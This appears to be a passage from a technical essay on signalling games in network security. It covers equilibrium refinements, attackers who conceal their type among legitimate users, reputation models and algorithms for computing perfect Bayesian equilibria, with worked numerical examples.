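A stricter test of the same family would give the same result. Cho and Sobel prove that D1 agrees with two generally stricter criteria in games where all sender types rank the receiver's responses the same way. The access-request game has this property because both attackers and employees want a higher chance of permission.

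#### How much weight D1 deserves

D1 requires the defender to rule out attackers completely because of a slight difference in how much risk the two types would accept, even though attackers would gain 2 if she acted on that belief. Banks and Sobel also defined a milder criterion called divinity. As Wolitzky describes it, the receiver may give the less easily tempted type some weight, but less than it had under the prior. If half of the users are attackers, a belief of 0.4 that a user is an attacker meets this requirement and still leads the defender to restrict, so the equilibrium survives. It does not survive if attackers make up less than 2/7 of users.

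The result also depends on the attacker's payoffs, which defenders seldom know precisely. In the earlier variant, where he loses only 1 if refused, he is more easily tempted than an employee. D1 would then rule out the employee, and the defender would treat an unexpected request as certainly hostile. When the attacker gains 2 from permission, the equilibrium fails D1 only if he loses more than 2 from refusal.

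A more basic objection to both criteria is what Wolitzky calls the Stiglitz critique. Both criteria are motivated by an imaginary speech in which the user explains why his surprising request shows that he is harmless. If users can make such speeches, the game should include them as moves, and attackers could make them too.

One alternative is to add enough noise that no action has probability zero. People do make stray requests, for example by clicking the wrong button or following outdated instructions. If half of the users are attackers, and employees make stray requests more than 2.5 times as often as attackers do, the defender's belief after a request is below 2/7, so she permits it and everybody has a reason to ask. If the ratio is lower, she restricts, and nobody makes a request deliberately. A defender could estimate at least the employees' rate of stray requests from her logs.

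Wolitzky also describes models in which observing the signal reduces the receiver's payoff. In some games, this removes threats that depend on watching for moves that never happen. It would not help here, because the defender can refuse every request by default without looking at any of them, and this default does not reduce her payoff if nobody makes a request.

### What a security model has to specify

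Calling a result a perfect Bayesian equilibrium therefore leaves several choices open. A model of this kind has to state:

- what each player sees and remembers, since Fudenberg and Tirole's definition needs observed actions and the standard existence theorem needs players who forget nothing;
- whether the types are independent, and if not, how a defender's own type affects her belief about the user;
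- what each player believes after every move that has probability zero in equilibrium, and how later evidence changes that belief;
- whether a player's own unexpected action leaves her belief about the other player intact;
- the size of ε in an approximate equilibrium, compared with the payoffs at stake, and the points in the game at which it applies;
- how the modeller chose among several equilibria, and whether a small change in the attacker's payoffs would reverse that choice.

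## Hiding now to attack later

In a game with several stages, an action earns an immediate payoff but also changes the other player's belief, so an attacker may pass up an easy gain that would reveal his type. In *Strategic Concealment of Environment Representations in Competitive Games* (2025), an attacker plans his moves around the defender's changing belief about his type. In *Asymmetric-Information Resource Allocation Games* (2026), the defender has the same problem, because she wants to hide which asset is the real one but each of her moves gives the attacker evidence about it.

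### Pooling, separating and partly revealing behaviour

Types pool when they all behave alike, and separate when each behaves differently, so that a single action identifies the type. Huang and Zhu call everything in between semi-separating. With two types and two actions, semi-separating behaviour requires at least one type to randomise. For example, an attacker might act like an employee only some of the time, so employee-like behaviour is reassuring but doesn't prove that the user is an employee.

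### A game of striking or waiting

Suppose we add a stage before the access-request game. An attacker can wait or strike openly, perhaps by stealing the files his account can already access. If he strikes, he gains 1 and the defender loses 1. Legitimate users always wait. Half of the users are attackers, and we assume for now that everybody knows the defender is primitive.

An attacker who attacks at stage one reveals his type, so he does not request access at stage two, and both players get 0 at that stage. We assume that after a first stage without an attack, the players use the equilibrium in which legitimate users request access.

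The value of waiting depends on p, the defender's belief that a quiet user is an attacker. If p is below her break-even point of 2/7, she permits every request and an attacker gets 2 at stage two. If p is above 2/7, he gets 0, as in the one-stage game.

If all attackers waited, p would be 0.5 and waiting would earn them nothing, so they would rather strike for 1. If all attackers struck, the defender would trust every quiet user, and an attacker who waited would get 2. In equilibrium they therefore randomise, so waiting must also be worth exactly 1. This is possible only at p = 2/7, where the defender is willing to permit requests with any probability. If attackers wait with probability w, Bayes' rule gives p = w/(1 + w), so w = 0.4. If the defender permits a request with probability q, it earns an attacker 5q − 3. Setting this equal to 1 gives q = 0.8.

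Among 100 users, 30 of the 50 attackers strike. The other 20 wait and then ask for access along with the 50 legitimate users. The defender loses 30 from the strikes and gains 10 from the requests, an average payoff of −0.2 per user. Hostile requests are as common as in the one-stage game, but she now permits 80 per cent of requests instead of 60, because attackers would not wait if she permitted fewer. This raises legitimate users' payoff from 0.2 to 0.6.

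If a strike were worth more than 2, every attacker would strike and the types would separate. If attackers made up less than 2/7 of users, they would all wait, so the types would pool and the defender would permit every request, as in the one-stage game. Attackers are presumably rare on most real networks, so the model predicts that they will nearly always hide.

The result also depends on which equilibrium is played at stage two. If nobody asked for access at stage two, attackers would gain nothing by waiting, so they would all strike at stage one and the defender would get −0.5. But every user who stayed quiet at stage one would then be legitimate, so the defender's threat to refuse a request would not be credible unless the request itself made her suspicious.

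#### Hiding the defender's type

Now suppose users think the defender is sophisticated with probability d = 0.5. She does not act at the first stage, so they learn nothing about her before they ask.

A sophisticated defender is indifferent between permitting and refusing a request when the probability that it is hostile is 1/6. Attackers now wait with probability 0.2, so after a quiet first stage the defender believes with probability 0.2/1.2 = 1/6 that it faces an attacker. The primitive defender then permits everything, and the sophisticated one permits with probability 0.8. A request earns an attacker 2 against the primitive defender and an average of 0 against the sophisticated one, so waiting is again worth 1.

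| Primitive defender, per 100 users | Type known | Type hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers who strike | 30 | 40 |
| Attackers who wait, then ask | 20 | 10 |
| Payoff from strikes | −30 | −40 |
| Payoff from requests | 10 | 30 |
| Average payoff per user | −0.2 | −0.1 |

The primitive defender is better off hiding her type, even though more attackers then strike early. When an attacker strikes rather than waits, she loses 1 now instead of the 2 she would lose by granting his request. The number of incidents is therefore a misleading measure of whether the bluff worked. The bluff would fail if she lost more than 2 from an open strike. The sophisticated defender gets −0.1 whether or not users know her type.

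The bluff also works with fewer sophisticated defenders than before. If only the primitive defender grants requests, an attacker who makes a request gets 2 − 10d on average. This now deters him if it is below the 1 he could get by striking, instead of below 0, so the threshold for d drops from 0.2 to 0.1.

#### Keeping the defender undecided

In both versions of the game, attackers randomise so that a quiet first stage leaves one type of defender at her break-even point. In *Deceptive Path Planning* (2025), Rostobaya, Berneburg and colleagues found the same pattern in a zero-sum game with many moves. An attacker travels across a map towards one of two goals, and the defender watches his route and divides her resources between the goals.

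In one example, the defender starts by assigning probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 to the attacker's two possible goals. An attacker with the less likely goal always takes the same route. An attacker with the likelier goal leaves that route early a third of the time and otherwise follows it for longer. If the attacker is still on the route after the early turn-off, the likelier goal has a weight of 0.6 × 2/3 = 0.4 and the other still has 0.4, so the defender now considers them equally likely, at 0.5 each.

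Only an attacker with the less likely goal can gain from this. An attacker with the more likely goal faces the same expected defence as if the defender had known his goal from the start. His detours still matter, because without them the defender could trust the route as evidence of the attacker's goal. Rostobaya and colleagues also found that keeping both goals plausible worked better than heading conspicuously for the wrong one.

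### Reputation against a series of opponents

The attacker in the two-stage game has only one chance to hide. Economists have studied how long such behaviour can last, using a game in which a chain store wants to frighten off competitors. Reinhard Selten devised the game, and *Reputation and Imperfect Information* (Kreps and Wilson, 1982) added private types to it.

A monopolist faces N potential entrants, one after another. If an entrant stays out, he gets 0 and the monopolist gets a, where a > 1. If he enters and the monopolist acquiesces, the entrant gets b, where 0 < b < 1, and the monopolist gets 0. If he enters and the monopolist fights, the entrant gets b − 1 and the monopolist gets −1. Everyone sees what happened to earlier entrants.

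In the only subgame perfect equilibrium, everybody enters and the monopolist never fights, even though it seems sensible to fight the first few entrants to scare off the rest. Selten pointed out that the monopolist has no reason to fight the last entrant, since nobody is left to scare. The last entrant therefore enters whatever happened before, so the monopolist has no reason to fight the second-last either, and so on back to the first.

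Kreps and Wilson supposed that the monopolist might be "strong", a type that prefers fighting to acquiescing. A weak monopolist can then fight to look strong. Entrants are numbered backwards, so entrant 1 is the last, and p is the current belief that the monopolist is strong. In equilibrium, entrant n stays out if p is above bⁿ and enters if p is below it.

Because bⁿ shrinks quickly as n grows, a very small chance of strength is enough to deter entrants early in a long game. If b = 1/2, a chance of one in a thousand deters every entrant with more than ten stages to go.

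They also worked through a case with b = 1/2 and an initial belief of 0.1 that the monopolist is strong. Every entrant stays out until three are left. Entrant 3 enters, because 0.1 is below 1/8. A weak monopolist fights with probability 1/3, so the probability of a fight is 0.1 + 0.9/3 = 0.4, and a fight raises the belief to 0.1/0.4 = 1/4. Entrant 2 is then indifferent between entering and staying out. If he enters and the monopolist fights again, the belief rises to 1/2, which leaves entrant 1 indifferent. A weak monopolist always acquiesces at the last stage. If it acquiesces earlier, every later entrant knows that it is weak and enters.

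The types therefore pool for most of a long game and reveal themselves only near the end, provided the monopolist is patient enough. If the monopolist values a next-stage payoff at less than 1/(a + 1) times the same payoff now, a weak monopolist acquiesces to the first entrant.

The equilibrium also depends on how entrants interpret unexpected moves. Other sequential equilibria exist, including one in which fighting makes the monopolist look weaker. Kreps and Wilson excluded these by requiring that fighting never reduce entrants' belief that the monopolist is strong. With that restriction, equilibrium behaviour is unique except for certain starting beliefs.

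#### When both sides have a reputation

In another version, the monopolist faces the same entrant throughout, and the entrant may also be strong, meaning that he gains from entering even if he has to fight. A weak entrant can then pretend to be strong by continuing to enter. Each weak player keeps fighting in the hope that the other will give in first.

This is easiest to analyse in continuous time. Let t be the time remaining, p the belief that the monopolist is strong and q the belief that the entrant is. Fighting costs a weak monopolist 1 per unit of time, and if the entrant gives in, it gets at over the rest of the game. For the monopolist to be indifferent between fighting on and giving in, the entrant must give in at a rate of 1/(at). Fighting costs a weak entrant 1 − b per unit of time and victory is worth bt, so the monopolist must give in at a rate of (1 − b)/(bt). As the fight goes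 on, each side becomes more convinced that the other is strong, and the beliefs move along the curve

q = pᶜ, where c = b/(a(1 − b)),

until both reach 1. If the initial beliefs are not on this curve, one of the weak players gives in immediately with just enough probability to bring them onto it.

For example, let a = 2 and b = 1/2, so that c = 1/2. Suppose the monopolist is strong with probability 0.04 and the entrant with probability 0.1. On the curve, q is 0.2 when p is 0.04. The entrant therefore gives in at once with probability 0.5, so if he enters, the monopolist's belief that he is strong doubles to 0.2. Although the entrant is more likely than the monopolist to be strong, he is the one who may back down immediately, because he loses more by fighting relative to what he could win. If he enters, two weak players may go on fighting for up to 96 per cent of the game.

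Such a contest requires both players to expect to meet again. Kreps and Wilson also considered a series of entrants who have the same payoffs but each play only once. The first entrant nearly always stays out if he is weak, because he would not play again and so could not benefit from a reputation.

### What carries over to security

A defender who investigates every minor intrusion, even when this costs more than the damage, may be acting like the monopolist. The contest between two reputations best fits an attacker who keeps returning to the same network. Opportunists who try a network once have no reputation to protect, so they should be easier to deter.

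A hidden attacker builds a different kind of reputation, one for being harmless. Sobel (1985), in *A Theory of Credibility*, studied people who earn trust by providing accurate information or useful services, and asked when they benefit from exploiting it. According to Bils, Judd and Smith (2024), the usual result in this literature is that people build trust early and exploit it later. For a defender, an account's good record is therefore weaker evidence of good intent when the account is about to gain access to something valuable.

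Other parts of the chain-store model fit security less well. Every entrant sees how the monopolist treated the previous ones, but attackers rarely see how a defender treated other attackers. Even an attacker with plenty of observations may not be able to infer the defender's type from them. In *Optimal Honeypot Ratio and Convergent Fictitious-Play Learning in Signaling Games* (2025), the attacker sees how often machines send a certain signal but not which of them are honeypots. Suppose he sees the signal 26 per cent of the time and knows that 20 per cent of machines are honeypots. To work out that honeypots send it 90 per cent of the time, he must also know that normal machines send it 10 per cent of the time. The researchers assume that he does.

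Reputations are also unusually fragile in the chain-store model, because a monopolist that gives in once loses its reputation for good. Kreps and Wilson admit that this makes reputation more powerful. On a real network, a defender may fail to respond because she missed the intrusion, and an attacker may survive an alert because employees set off alerts too. A mistake therefore does less damage, and the incentive to avoid one is probably weaker.

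The chain-store players also know when the game will end. *Le Bureau des Légendes* models a double agent working for two rival intelligence agencies, and the approaching end is one reason the deception must eventually collapse. A network defender seldom knows how close an intruder is to his target, so she can't rely on becoming more suspicious at the right moment.

The most serious problem is the choice of types. Kreps and Wilson suspected that a modeller could get almost any result from a long game by choosing the right small uncertainty, and noted that game theory provides no way to choose it. For example, a one-in-a-thousand chance that the defender enjoys hunting intruders could deter attackers for most of a long game. Anyone who uses this result needs evidence that attackers believe the defender might be of this type.

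### Defenders who conceal their spending

Zhuang, Bier and Alagoz (2010), in *Modeling secrecy and deception in a multiple-period attacker–defender signaling game*, studied a defender with a private type and an attacker without one. In each period, the defender pays for either short-term protection, such as police patrols, or capital defences, which keep half their effect in the next period. She then tells the truth about her choice, lies or says nothing. The attacker hears her statement, if she makes one, and decides whether to attack. An attack succeeds with probability 1/(1 + e), where e is the strength of her protection.

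Most of the researchers' examples have two periods and a target worth 20 to both sides, and the attacker initially assigns probability 0.9 to one of two defender types. Compared with telling the truth, silence lowers the defender's payoff by 1 and lying lowers it by 2, so she has no reason to hide anything unless it changes the attacker's behaviour. The researchers computed equilibria for several attack costs.

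The researchers found deception when the defender's costs were private. Suppose an attack costs 8 and one defender in ten finds patrols expensive, perhaps because her voters dislike them. Patrols have a strength of 2, so attacking them gains 20/3, or about 6.7, before costs. New capital has a strength of 1, so attacking it gains 10. The defender who finds patrols expensive buys capital and claims to have bought patrols. The attacker hears the same claim from both types and expects to gain 0.9 × 6.7 + 0.1 × 10 = 7, less than the attack's cost, so he stays away. He learns the truth before the second period, but by then the old and new capital together are just strong enough to deter him. When the attacker could not observe past spending, they found a case in which the deception lasted for both periods.

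In some equilibria, a defender also uses secrecy to distinguish itself from other types. In one, a strong defender's patrols are twice as effective as a weak defender's, and an attack costs 4. The strong defender says nothing and the weak one tells the truth. The attacker attacks either type in the first period but does not attack the silent defender in the second.

This equilibrium looks doubtful, because a weak defender could gain by staying silent too. She would lose 1 by doing so, but the attacker would take her for a strong defender and not attack her in the second period, so she would avoid an expected loss of 6 after discounting. The algorithm seems to miss this deviation because it recalculates the attacker's belief whenever a defender changes her strategy, as though he could see the change. In a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, he would still believe that only strong defenders stay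 silent.

Zhuang and colleagues acknowledge other limits. Their algorithm does not search for mixed strategies. When it finds several equilibria, it picks one with the highest combined payoff, although an attacker and a defender have no reason to cooperate on this. Secrecy and deception were rarer in their results than in practice, which they suspect is partly because the model assumes full rationality and common knowledge.

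### Attackers who mislead a learning defender

Nguyen, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Deception in Finitely Repeated Security Games*, gave the private type to the attacker. In each of two or three rounds, the defender chooses which targets to protect and the attacker chooses one to attack. His type determines what each target is worth to him, and she learns about it from his choices. The researchers count an attack as a lie if another target would have given him a higher payoff in that round. They generated payoffs at random and averaged the results over 220 games for each setting.

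With two attacker types, the attacker lied most often when the defender was uncertain about the type. Lying increased with the number of targets, which gave the attacker more ways to lie, and fell when the defender could protect nearly all of them. First-round lies were somewhat more common in three-round games than in two-round games, because the attacker had more time to benefit from them.

These games have no legitimate users, so their results may not hold where an attacker is hiding among employees. In the two-stage game, when attackers are rare enough, the defender is almost sure that any given user is harmless. Attackers still always wait, because one open attack would destroy that trust.

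Nguyen and colleagues also tested a defender who updates her beliefs by Bayes' rule but assumes that the attacker always takes the best immediate target. Attackers who exploited this assumption gained a lot and left her worse off. A defender who allowed for deception avoided most of that loss.

In the two-stage game, a primitive defender who makes the same mistake and assumes that all attackers strike immediately will trust every quiet user and permit every request. Attackers who realise this will all wait, and her payoff will fall from −0.2 to 0.5(−2) + 0.5(1) = −0.5. She may also take the absence of strikes at the first stage as a good sign.

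Announcing the defence can sometimes remove the attacker's incentive to lie. Nguyen and colleagues considered a defender who announces her probabilities of protecting each target before every round. For two targets, two attacker types and one guard, they proved that there is an equilibrium in which the attacker always attacks the target that is best for him in the current round, provided that the defender does not randomise between announcements.

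This does not extend to the two-stage game. If the defender announces her rule for requests after the first stage, she will still choose it to suit her belief about quiet users, so attackers will still wait 40 per cent of the time. To stop them from waiting, she would have to commit before the first stage to permitting slightly less than 80 per cent of requests. Every attacker would then attack in the first stage, but her payoff would still be about −0.2.

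## Computing an equilibrium

We solved the game of striking or waiting by guessing that attackers would randomise and then finding the probabilities that made everybody indifferent. With more stages and types, guessing stops working, and the order of calculation becomes a problem because beliefs and optimal strategies depend on each other. We calculate beliefs forward in time from the prior, but optimal strategies backward, because a user can judge a move only if he knows what the later stages are worth to him, which depends on what the defender will believe by then.

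*Forward-Backward Dynamic Programming for LQG Dynamic Games with Partial and Asymmetric Information* (Guan, Shames and Summers, 2026) compares this to a boundary value problem, where some conditions apply at the start of a path and others at its end. It notes that no universal algorithm separates the two calculations. Huang and Zhu guess the beliefs, compute strategies that are optimal under them, and then correct the beliefs.

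### The last stage as an optimisation problem

Huang and Zhu begin with the last stage, where nobody has to think about the future. For given beliefs it is a one-stage Bayesian game, and they turn the search for its equilibrium into an optimisation problem. Apart from the sign of one variable, the problem is to choose both players' strategies, and a number v(θ) for every type θ of either player, so as to maximise

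Σ α(θ) [U(θ) − v(θ)]

subject to

v(θ) ≥ U(a, θ) for every type θ and every action a that it can take.

Here U(θ) is the payoff that type θ expects from its strategy, U(a, θ) is the payoff it would expect from always taking action a, and the weights α(θ) can be any positive numbers. A mixture of actions cannot have a higher expected payoff than the best action in it, so U(θ) never exceeds v(θ) and the sum is never positive. The sum reaches zero only if every type does as well as its best action, which is the definition of a Bayesian Nash equilibrium. Since a finite game always has such an equilibrium, the maximum is zero.

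We can check this on the original access-request game, where half of the users are attackers and everybody knows the defender's type. As before, q is the probability that the defender permits a request, and a and l are the probabilities that an attacker and a legitimate user request access. The table shows how far each player's payoff falls below that of its best action, with all weights equal to 1.

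| q, a, l | Defender | Attacker | Legitimate user | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.4, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | −1.5 |
| 0.55, 0.2, 0.5 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 | −0.1 |

The program can find either kind of equilibrium and has no criterion for choosing between them, so the solver's starting point may determine whether the defender gets 0.1 or 0.

The last row shows a different difficulty, because a solver that looks only for small improvements could stop there. The objective multiplies the defender's probabilities by the user's, which makes the program bilinear, and bilinear programs can have points that look optimal when compared only with nearby points. A small change to q, a or l alone does not raise the sum above −0.1, although changing all three together does. We know the true maximum, so a result of −0.1 shows that the search has not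 finished. Huang and Zhu used BARON, which searches for the global optimum. An exercise in their 2018 chapter suggests fmincon, which searches locally.

The chapter's version of the program also uses the players' beliefs as the weights. A type with probability zero then drops out of the sum, so the program no longer checks whether that type's strategy is optimal. This matters in games with several stages because an attacker has to know what he could gain once the defender is certain he is an employee. The 2019 version avoids this problem because its weights are positive.

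### Earlier stages and the loop

For stage k, Huang and Zhu solve the same program with a larger payoff. Each player's stage payoff Jᵢᵏ becomes

Jᵢᵏ + Vᵢᵏ⁺¹(fᵏ(xᵏ, a₁ᵏ, a₂ᵏ), θᵢ),

where the second term is what type θᵢ expects to earn from the next state onwards. The last stage supplies these values for the one before it, and so on back to stage 0. There is one program for each state at each stage. Their industrial example has two possible states at the first stage, three at the second and four at the third, so one backward pass takes nine programs.

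The beliefs stay fixed during the pass. This suits a player who considers deviating, because the opponent cannot see a change of strategy. The pass produces a DBNE, an equilibrium under beliefs that may still be wrong, so Huang and Zhu repeat the calculation:

1. Assign a belief to every state at every stage.
2. Solve the programs from the last stage to the first.
3. Starting from the prior, update the beliefs using the new strategies.
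4. Stop if no type can gain more than ε by deviating under the updated beliefs. Otherwise, return to step 2.

Guan and colleagues use the same pattern for zero-sum games with linear dynamics, and compare it to optimising one block of variables while holding the others fixed. Even there, to keep the beliefs manageable, they make the strong simplification that each player assumes the other's estimate of the state is the same as its own.

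Huang and Zhu report that their loop converged quickly, but they do not prove that it must.

### When the loop does not settle

It fails on the game of striking or waiting. Half of the users are attackers, the defender is known to be primitive, and a strike earns an attacker 1. The state records whether the user struck, so remembering only the state loses no information. Suppose the loop starts with the prior as the belief about a quiet user, and the solver returns an equilibrium with requests whenever one exists.

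| Pass | Belief that a quiet user is an attacker | Share of requests permitted | Value of waiting | What attackers do | Updated belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 60% | 0 | All strike | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 100% | 2 | All wait | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 60% | 0 | All strike | 0 |

The loop alternates between these two passes forever unless ε is at least 0.8. After the first pass, the defender would gain 0.8 by changing her rule to suit the updated belief, and after the second she would gain 1.5. The game does have an equilibrium, however, in which attackers wait with probability 0.4 and the defender permits 80 per cent of requests.

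Huang and Zhu write in the 2018 chapter that no equilibrium exists if the iteration does not converge. This example shows that the inference is wrong. An equilibrium is a set of beliefs and strategies that reproduce each other, and repeated correction need not lead towards it. Here every correction overshoots, because the value of waiting jumps from 2 to 0 as the belief passes 2/7.

Starting from the right belief would not be enough either. When the belief is exactly 2/7, the defender is willing to permit any share of requests from 60 to 100 per cent, and the program will not necessarily select the 80 per cent that makes attackers indifferent. Even if it did, the attackers could wait with any probability, and only 0.4 would reproduce the belief of 2/7.

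Averaging over passes, a common remedy for such cycles, only partly works here. If each pass used the average waiting rate so far, that rate would approach 0.4. But the defender would permit all requests in 40 per cent of passes and 60 per cent of requests in the rest, so the average share she permits would approach 76 per cent. Waiting would then be worth 0.8, and attackers would prefer to strike.

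The loop can also fail because of the beliefs it assigns to states that nobody reaches. Suppose one user in a hundred is an attacker. In the natural equilibrium all attackers wait, since striking would reveal their type. Now suppose the loop assigns the prior to unreached states, as Huang and Zhu do with full histories. If all attackers wait, the defender would still think a striker 99 per cent likely to be harmless, and the striker could gain 1 from the strike and 2 from a request. All attackers therefore strike. The next update correctly identifies strikers as attackers, so in the following pass they all wait, and the cycle repeats. As in the earlier example of this rule, no exact equilibrium satisfies the rule, although an ordinary perfect Bayesian equilibrium exists.

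The chapter defines its equilibrium over full histories, but for the computation it assumes that players condition only on the current state and their type. The existence theorem does not cover strategies restricted in this way, so a search over them may fail even though an equilibrium exists when players can use the full history.

### Replacing beliefs with a count

In their 2018 paper on infrastructure networks, Huang and Zhu avoid the loop by making the belief update independent of the strategies. This is their one-sided model, where a user's type θ runs from harmless (0) to most damaging (1). The defender sorts his possible moves into categories numbered from 0 to n by how suspicious they are. Huang and Zhu then assume that a user of type θ produces category k with the binomial probability

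P(k | θ) = C(n, k) θᵏ (1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ᵏ,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The defender's belief about θ starts as a beta distribution, whose density is proportional to θ^(α−1) (1 − θ)^(β−1). Multiplying the two gives another beta distribution, in which α has become α + k and β has become β + n − k. Statisticians call a prior with this property conjugate. Instead of updating a whole curve, the defender adds to two totals, and since the sum of the totals is known at every stage, she needs to keep only one of them.

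Huang and Zhu's example starts with α = 1 and β = 2, which gives θ an average of 1/3. Its two categories are coded as 1 for a request for privileges or an attempt to move to another machine, and 0 for inaction. Two suspicious moves raise the average from 1/3 to 0.6, while two quiet stages would instead lower it to 0.2. Huang and Zhu add the running total of these values to the state. At stage k there are at most kn + 1 possible totals, each with a known belief, so a single backward pass solves the game.

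The drawback is that the defender's beliefs need not match the users' strategies. Under the binomial formula with two categories, a user who could do twice as much damage makes suspicious moves twice as often, whatever he stands to gain. In Huang and Zhu's results, however, attackers stay stealthy in the computer network and act aggressively once they reach the plant. If every dangerous user keeps quiet for two stages, the defender's average estimate still falls from 1/3 to 0.2, although she has learnt nothing. The attacker knows her formula and can count on this. The method finds good strategies against a defender who interprets behaviour in a fixed way, but the result is a perfect Bayesian equilibrium only if users' behaviour happens to match the formula.

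The game also differs slightly from the two-sided one because the attacker learns the defender's policy from an insider before choosing his own. This makes the defender the leader and the attacker the follower, although Huang and Zhu still call the solution a perfect Bayesian Nash equilibrium.

### Making the public belief part of the state

Ouyang and colleagues avoid the loop in a more principled way, by solving the game for every belief the players might hold. They treat the public belief, which all players can calculate, as part of the state. Their algorithm starts at the last stage, solves a one-stage Bayesian game for each possible public belief, and records each type's payoff. At earlier stages, the value of a move is its immediate payoff plus the payoff recorded for the belief it leads to. After solving the first stage, the algorithm only has to look up the solution for the prior.

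The circularity remains, but only within each stage. The new belief depends on the strategies at that stage, and these have to be optimal given the new belief. The algorithm therefore has to find a fixed point, where the strategies and the update rule are consistent with each other. Ouyang and colleagues say each step is about as hard as finding a perfect Bayesian equilibrium of a two-stage game.

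In the game of striking or waiting, the algorithm would first record the value of a quiet start to an attacker, which is 2 if the belief is below 2/7 and 0 if it is above. It would then look for a waiting probability w that is optimal when the belief is w/(1 + w). The only solution is w = 0.4, which gives a belief of exactly 2/7 and requires the value there to be 1. At that belief, the last stage has equilibria worth anything from 0 to 2 to an attacker, and the algorithm has to pick one before it computes which value the first stage requires. If it picks one with a value other than 1, the first stage has no solution. To avoid this, an implementation would have to keep the whole range of values, or go back and choose again.

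A computer also cannot store a value for every belief between 0 and 1. With steps of 0.01, it would store a value of 2 at a belief of 0.28 and a value of 0 at 0.29, and would find no belief at which attackers are indifferent. Drawing a straight line between these points gives a value of 1 at 0.285 and a waiting probability of 0.399, which is close enough for most purposes.

#### Jumps and existence

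Such jumps are common. Ouyang and colleagues give an example with two devices that share a radio channel and lose a transmission if both send at once. In the second and last period, a device that is likely to have a packet waiting gets the channel, while the other holds back. Suppose one device has a packet with probability 0.5. For the other device, having a packet is worth 0 if the public belief that it has one is below 2/3, and 1 if that belief is above 2/3.

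The usual existence proofs need payoffs that change smoothly with strategies, so Ouyang and colleagues cannot use them to prove that their kind of equilibrium always exists when payoffs have these jumps. They prove existence for games in which no player's private information affects its own payoff and no player's moves affect the hidden states. In most security games the attacker's type affects his own payoff, so the result does not cover them.

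Ouyang and colleagues conjectured that an equilibrium of this kind exists in their general model too. Tang and colleagues' coin game, described earlier, appears to be a counterexample, because Bob has to respond differently to two moves that leave him with the same public belief. Ouyang and colleagues also let strategies depend on the belief one would hold without drawing any inference from the players' choices, but that belief is one half after either move, so it does not help Bob tell the moves apart.

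#### Related methods

Vasal, Sinha and Anastasopoulos developed a similar method for players with private types. For each public belief, the method searches for a rule that assigns action probabilities to every type and is optimal when all players update their beliefs using that same rule. A forward pass then starts from the prior and computes the strategies and beliefs after each history.

*A Unified Approach to Dynamic Decision Problems with Asymmetric Information Part II* (Tavafoghi, Ouyang and Teneketzis, 2018) lists the assumptions behind these methods: all players see all actions, each player knows its own type or private state exactly, and the private states evolve independently given the actions. Huang and Zhu's model meets these assumptions if the players' types are initially independent, because types in that model never change.

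Tavafoghi and colleagues extend the approach to hidden actions and private, noisy observations, which would cover a defender who sees only alerts. Their main condition is that if one player can detect a deviation, everybody must be able to detect it from public information. A honeypot with a silent alarm could break this condition. If no user touches the honeypot in equilibrium and the alarm never goes off by accident, the defender knows when it goes off that the user has deviated, but the user does not know that she has detected it.

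### Learning from regret

Konicki and colleagues instead have the players learn by repeated play. Their algorithm, PBE-CFR, adapts counterfactual regret minimisation, a method that first became known for solving poker. In each round, the algorithm goes through every point at which a player might have to move and calculates each action's regret, which is how much more that action would have earned than the current strategy. It adds up the regrets over the rounds and chooses actions with larger positive totals more often. It then returns the average of the strategies over all rounds.

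The original method gives little weight to points that the players rarely reach, so it can leave empty threats in place. PBE-CFR calculates the regret at each point as if play had already reached it, using the player's belief about what has happened. After every round it updates the beliefs by Bayes' rule. Where the rule does not apply, it spreads the belief evenly over the most plausible histories. This choice can affect the outcome. For example, if no user requests access, the algorithm may treat both types as equally plausible sources of an unexpected request. The defender would then respond to such a request by assigning probability 0.5 to the user being an attacker, even if only one user in a hundred is. She would therefore restrict, which deters all users from making requests.

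#### The zero-sum guarantee

For two-player zero-sum games, Konicki and colleagues prove that the algorithm converges to a perfect Bayesian equilibrium. After T rounds, the regret at any point is at most

Δ|A| / √T,

where Δ is the difference between the player's highest and lowest payoffs and |A| is the number of actions. In the zero-sum version of the access-request game, Δ is 5 and there are two actions, so 10,000 rounds guarantee a regret of at most 0.1, and a million guarantee 0.01. This is a worst-case bound, and actual convergence is often faster.

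The guarantee does not carry over to nonzero-sum games because averaging each player's strategy separately loses the coordination between them. In Nash's example, two players each get 1 if their choices match and lose 10 if they do not. Suppose they both choose the first action in two thirds of the rounds and both choose the second in the rest. They always match, so neither has any regret. But if each then plays their average strategy independently, their choices differ four times in nine, and either would do better by always choosing the first action.

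#### Results on nonzero-sum games

Konicki and colleagues therefore tested nonzero-sum games by experiment. They used about 2,000 games derived from a card game with random payoffs, in which neither player sees the chance event that partly determines the payoffs. For each game they recorded the most a player could gain by changing one action at any point. With payoffs of around 10, the averages were small:

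| Rounds | Smaller games | Larger games |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.0104 | 0.0113 |
| 1,000 | 0.0080 | 0.0099 |
| 2,000 | 0.0078 | 0.0097 |
| 5,000 | 0.0073 | 0.0096 |

These are good approximations, but the improvement slows sharply. Ten times as many rounds reduced the regret by 30 per cent in the smaller games and 15 per cent in the larger ones. If regret had fallen at the rate given by the zero-sum bound, it would have dropped by 68 per cent. PBE-CFR may therefore be settling near an equilibrium of these games without converging to it. It took somewhat longer to run than the original method, but the times were of the same order of magnitude.

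They also used PBE-CFR on games too complex to write down, building up a simplified game step by step with payoffs from a simulator. In a card game, choosing new strategies using perfect Bayesian equilibria mostly gave a more accurate model than using ordinary Nash equilibria. In a bargaining game there was no clear difference, possibly because the players soon revealed most of what they knew. None of the tests involved a security game, but the approach might be useful to a defender with a good simulator of her network.

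### What a zero-sum game makes easier

The optimisation problem for the last stage shows why zero-sum games are so much simpler. Let the weights be the prior probabilities of the types. If the payoffs sum to zero, the two players' expected payoffs cancel out of the objective, and only the numbers v(θ) are left. All the products disappear, and the bilinear program becomes a linear one, without false peaks. In the access-request game, the attacker's column sums to zero and drops out, but the legitimate user's does not. With v₁, v_A and v_L for the defender, the attacker and the legitimate user, the objective becomes

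l(2q − 1) − v₁ − 0.5v_A − 0.5v_L.

The one remaining product comes from the user whose interests the defender shares.

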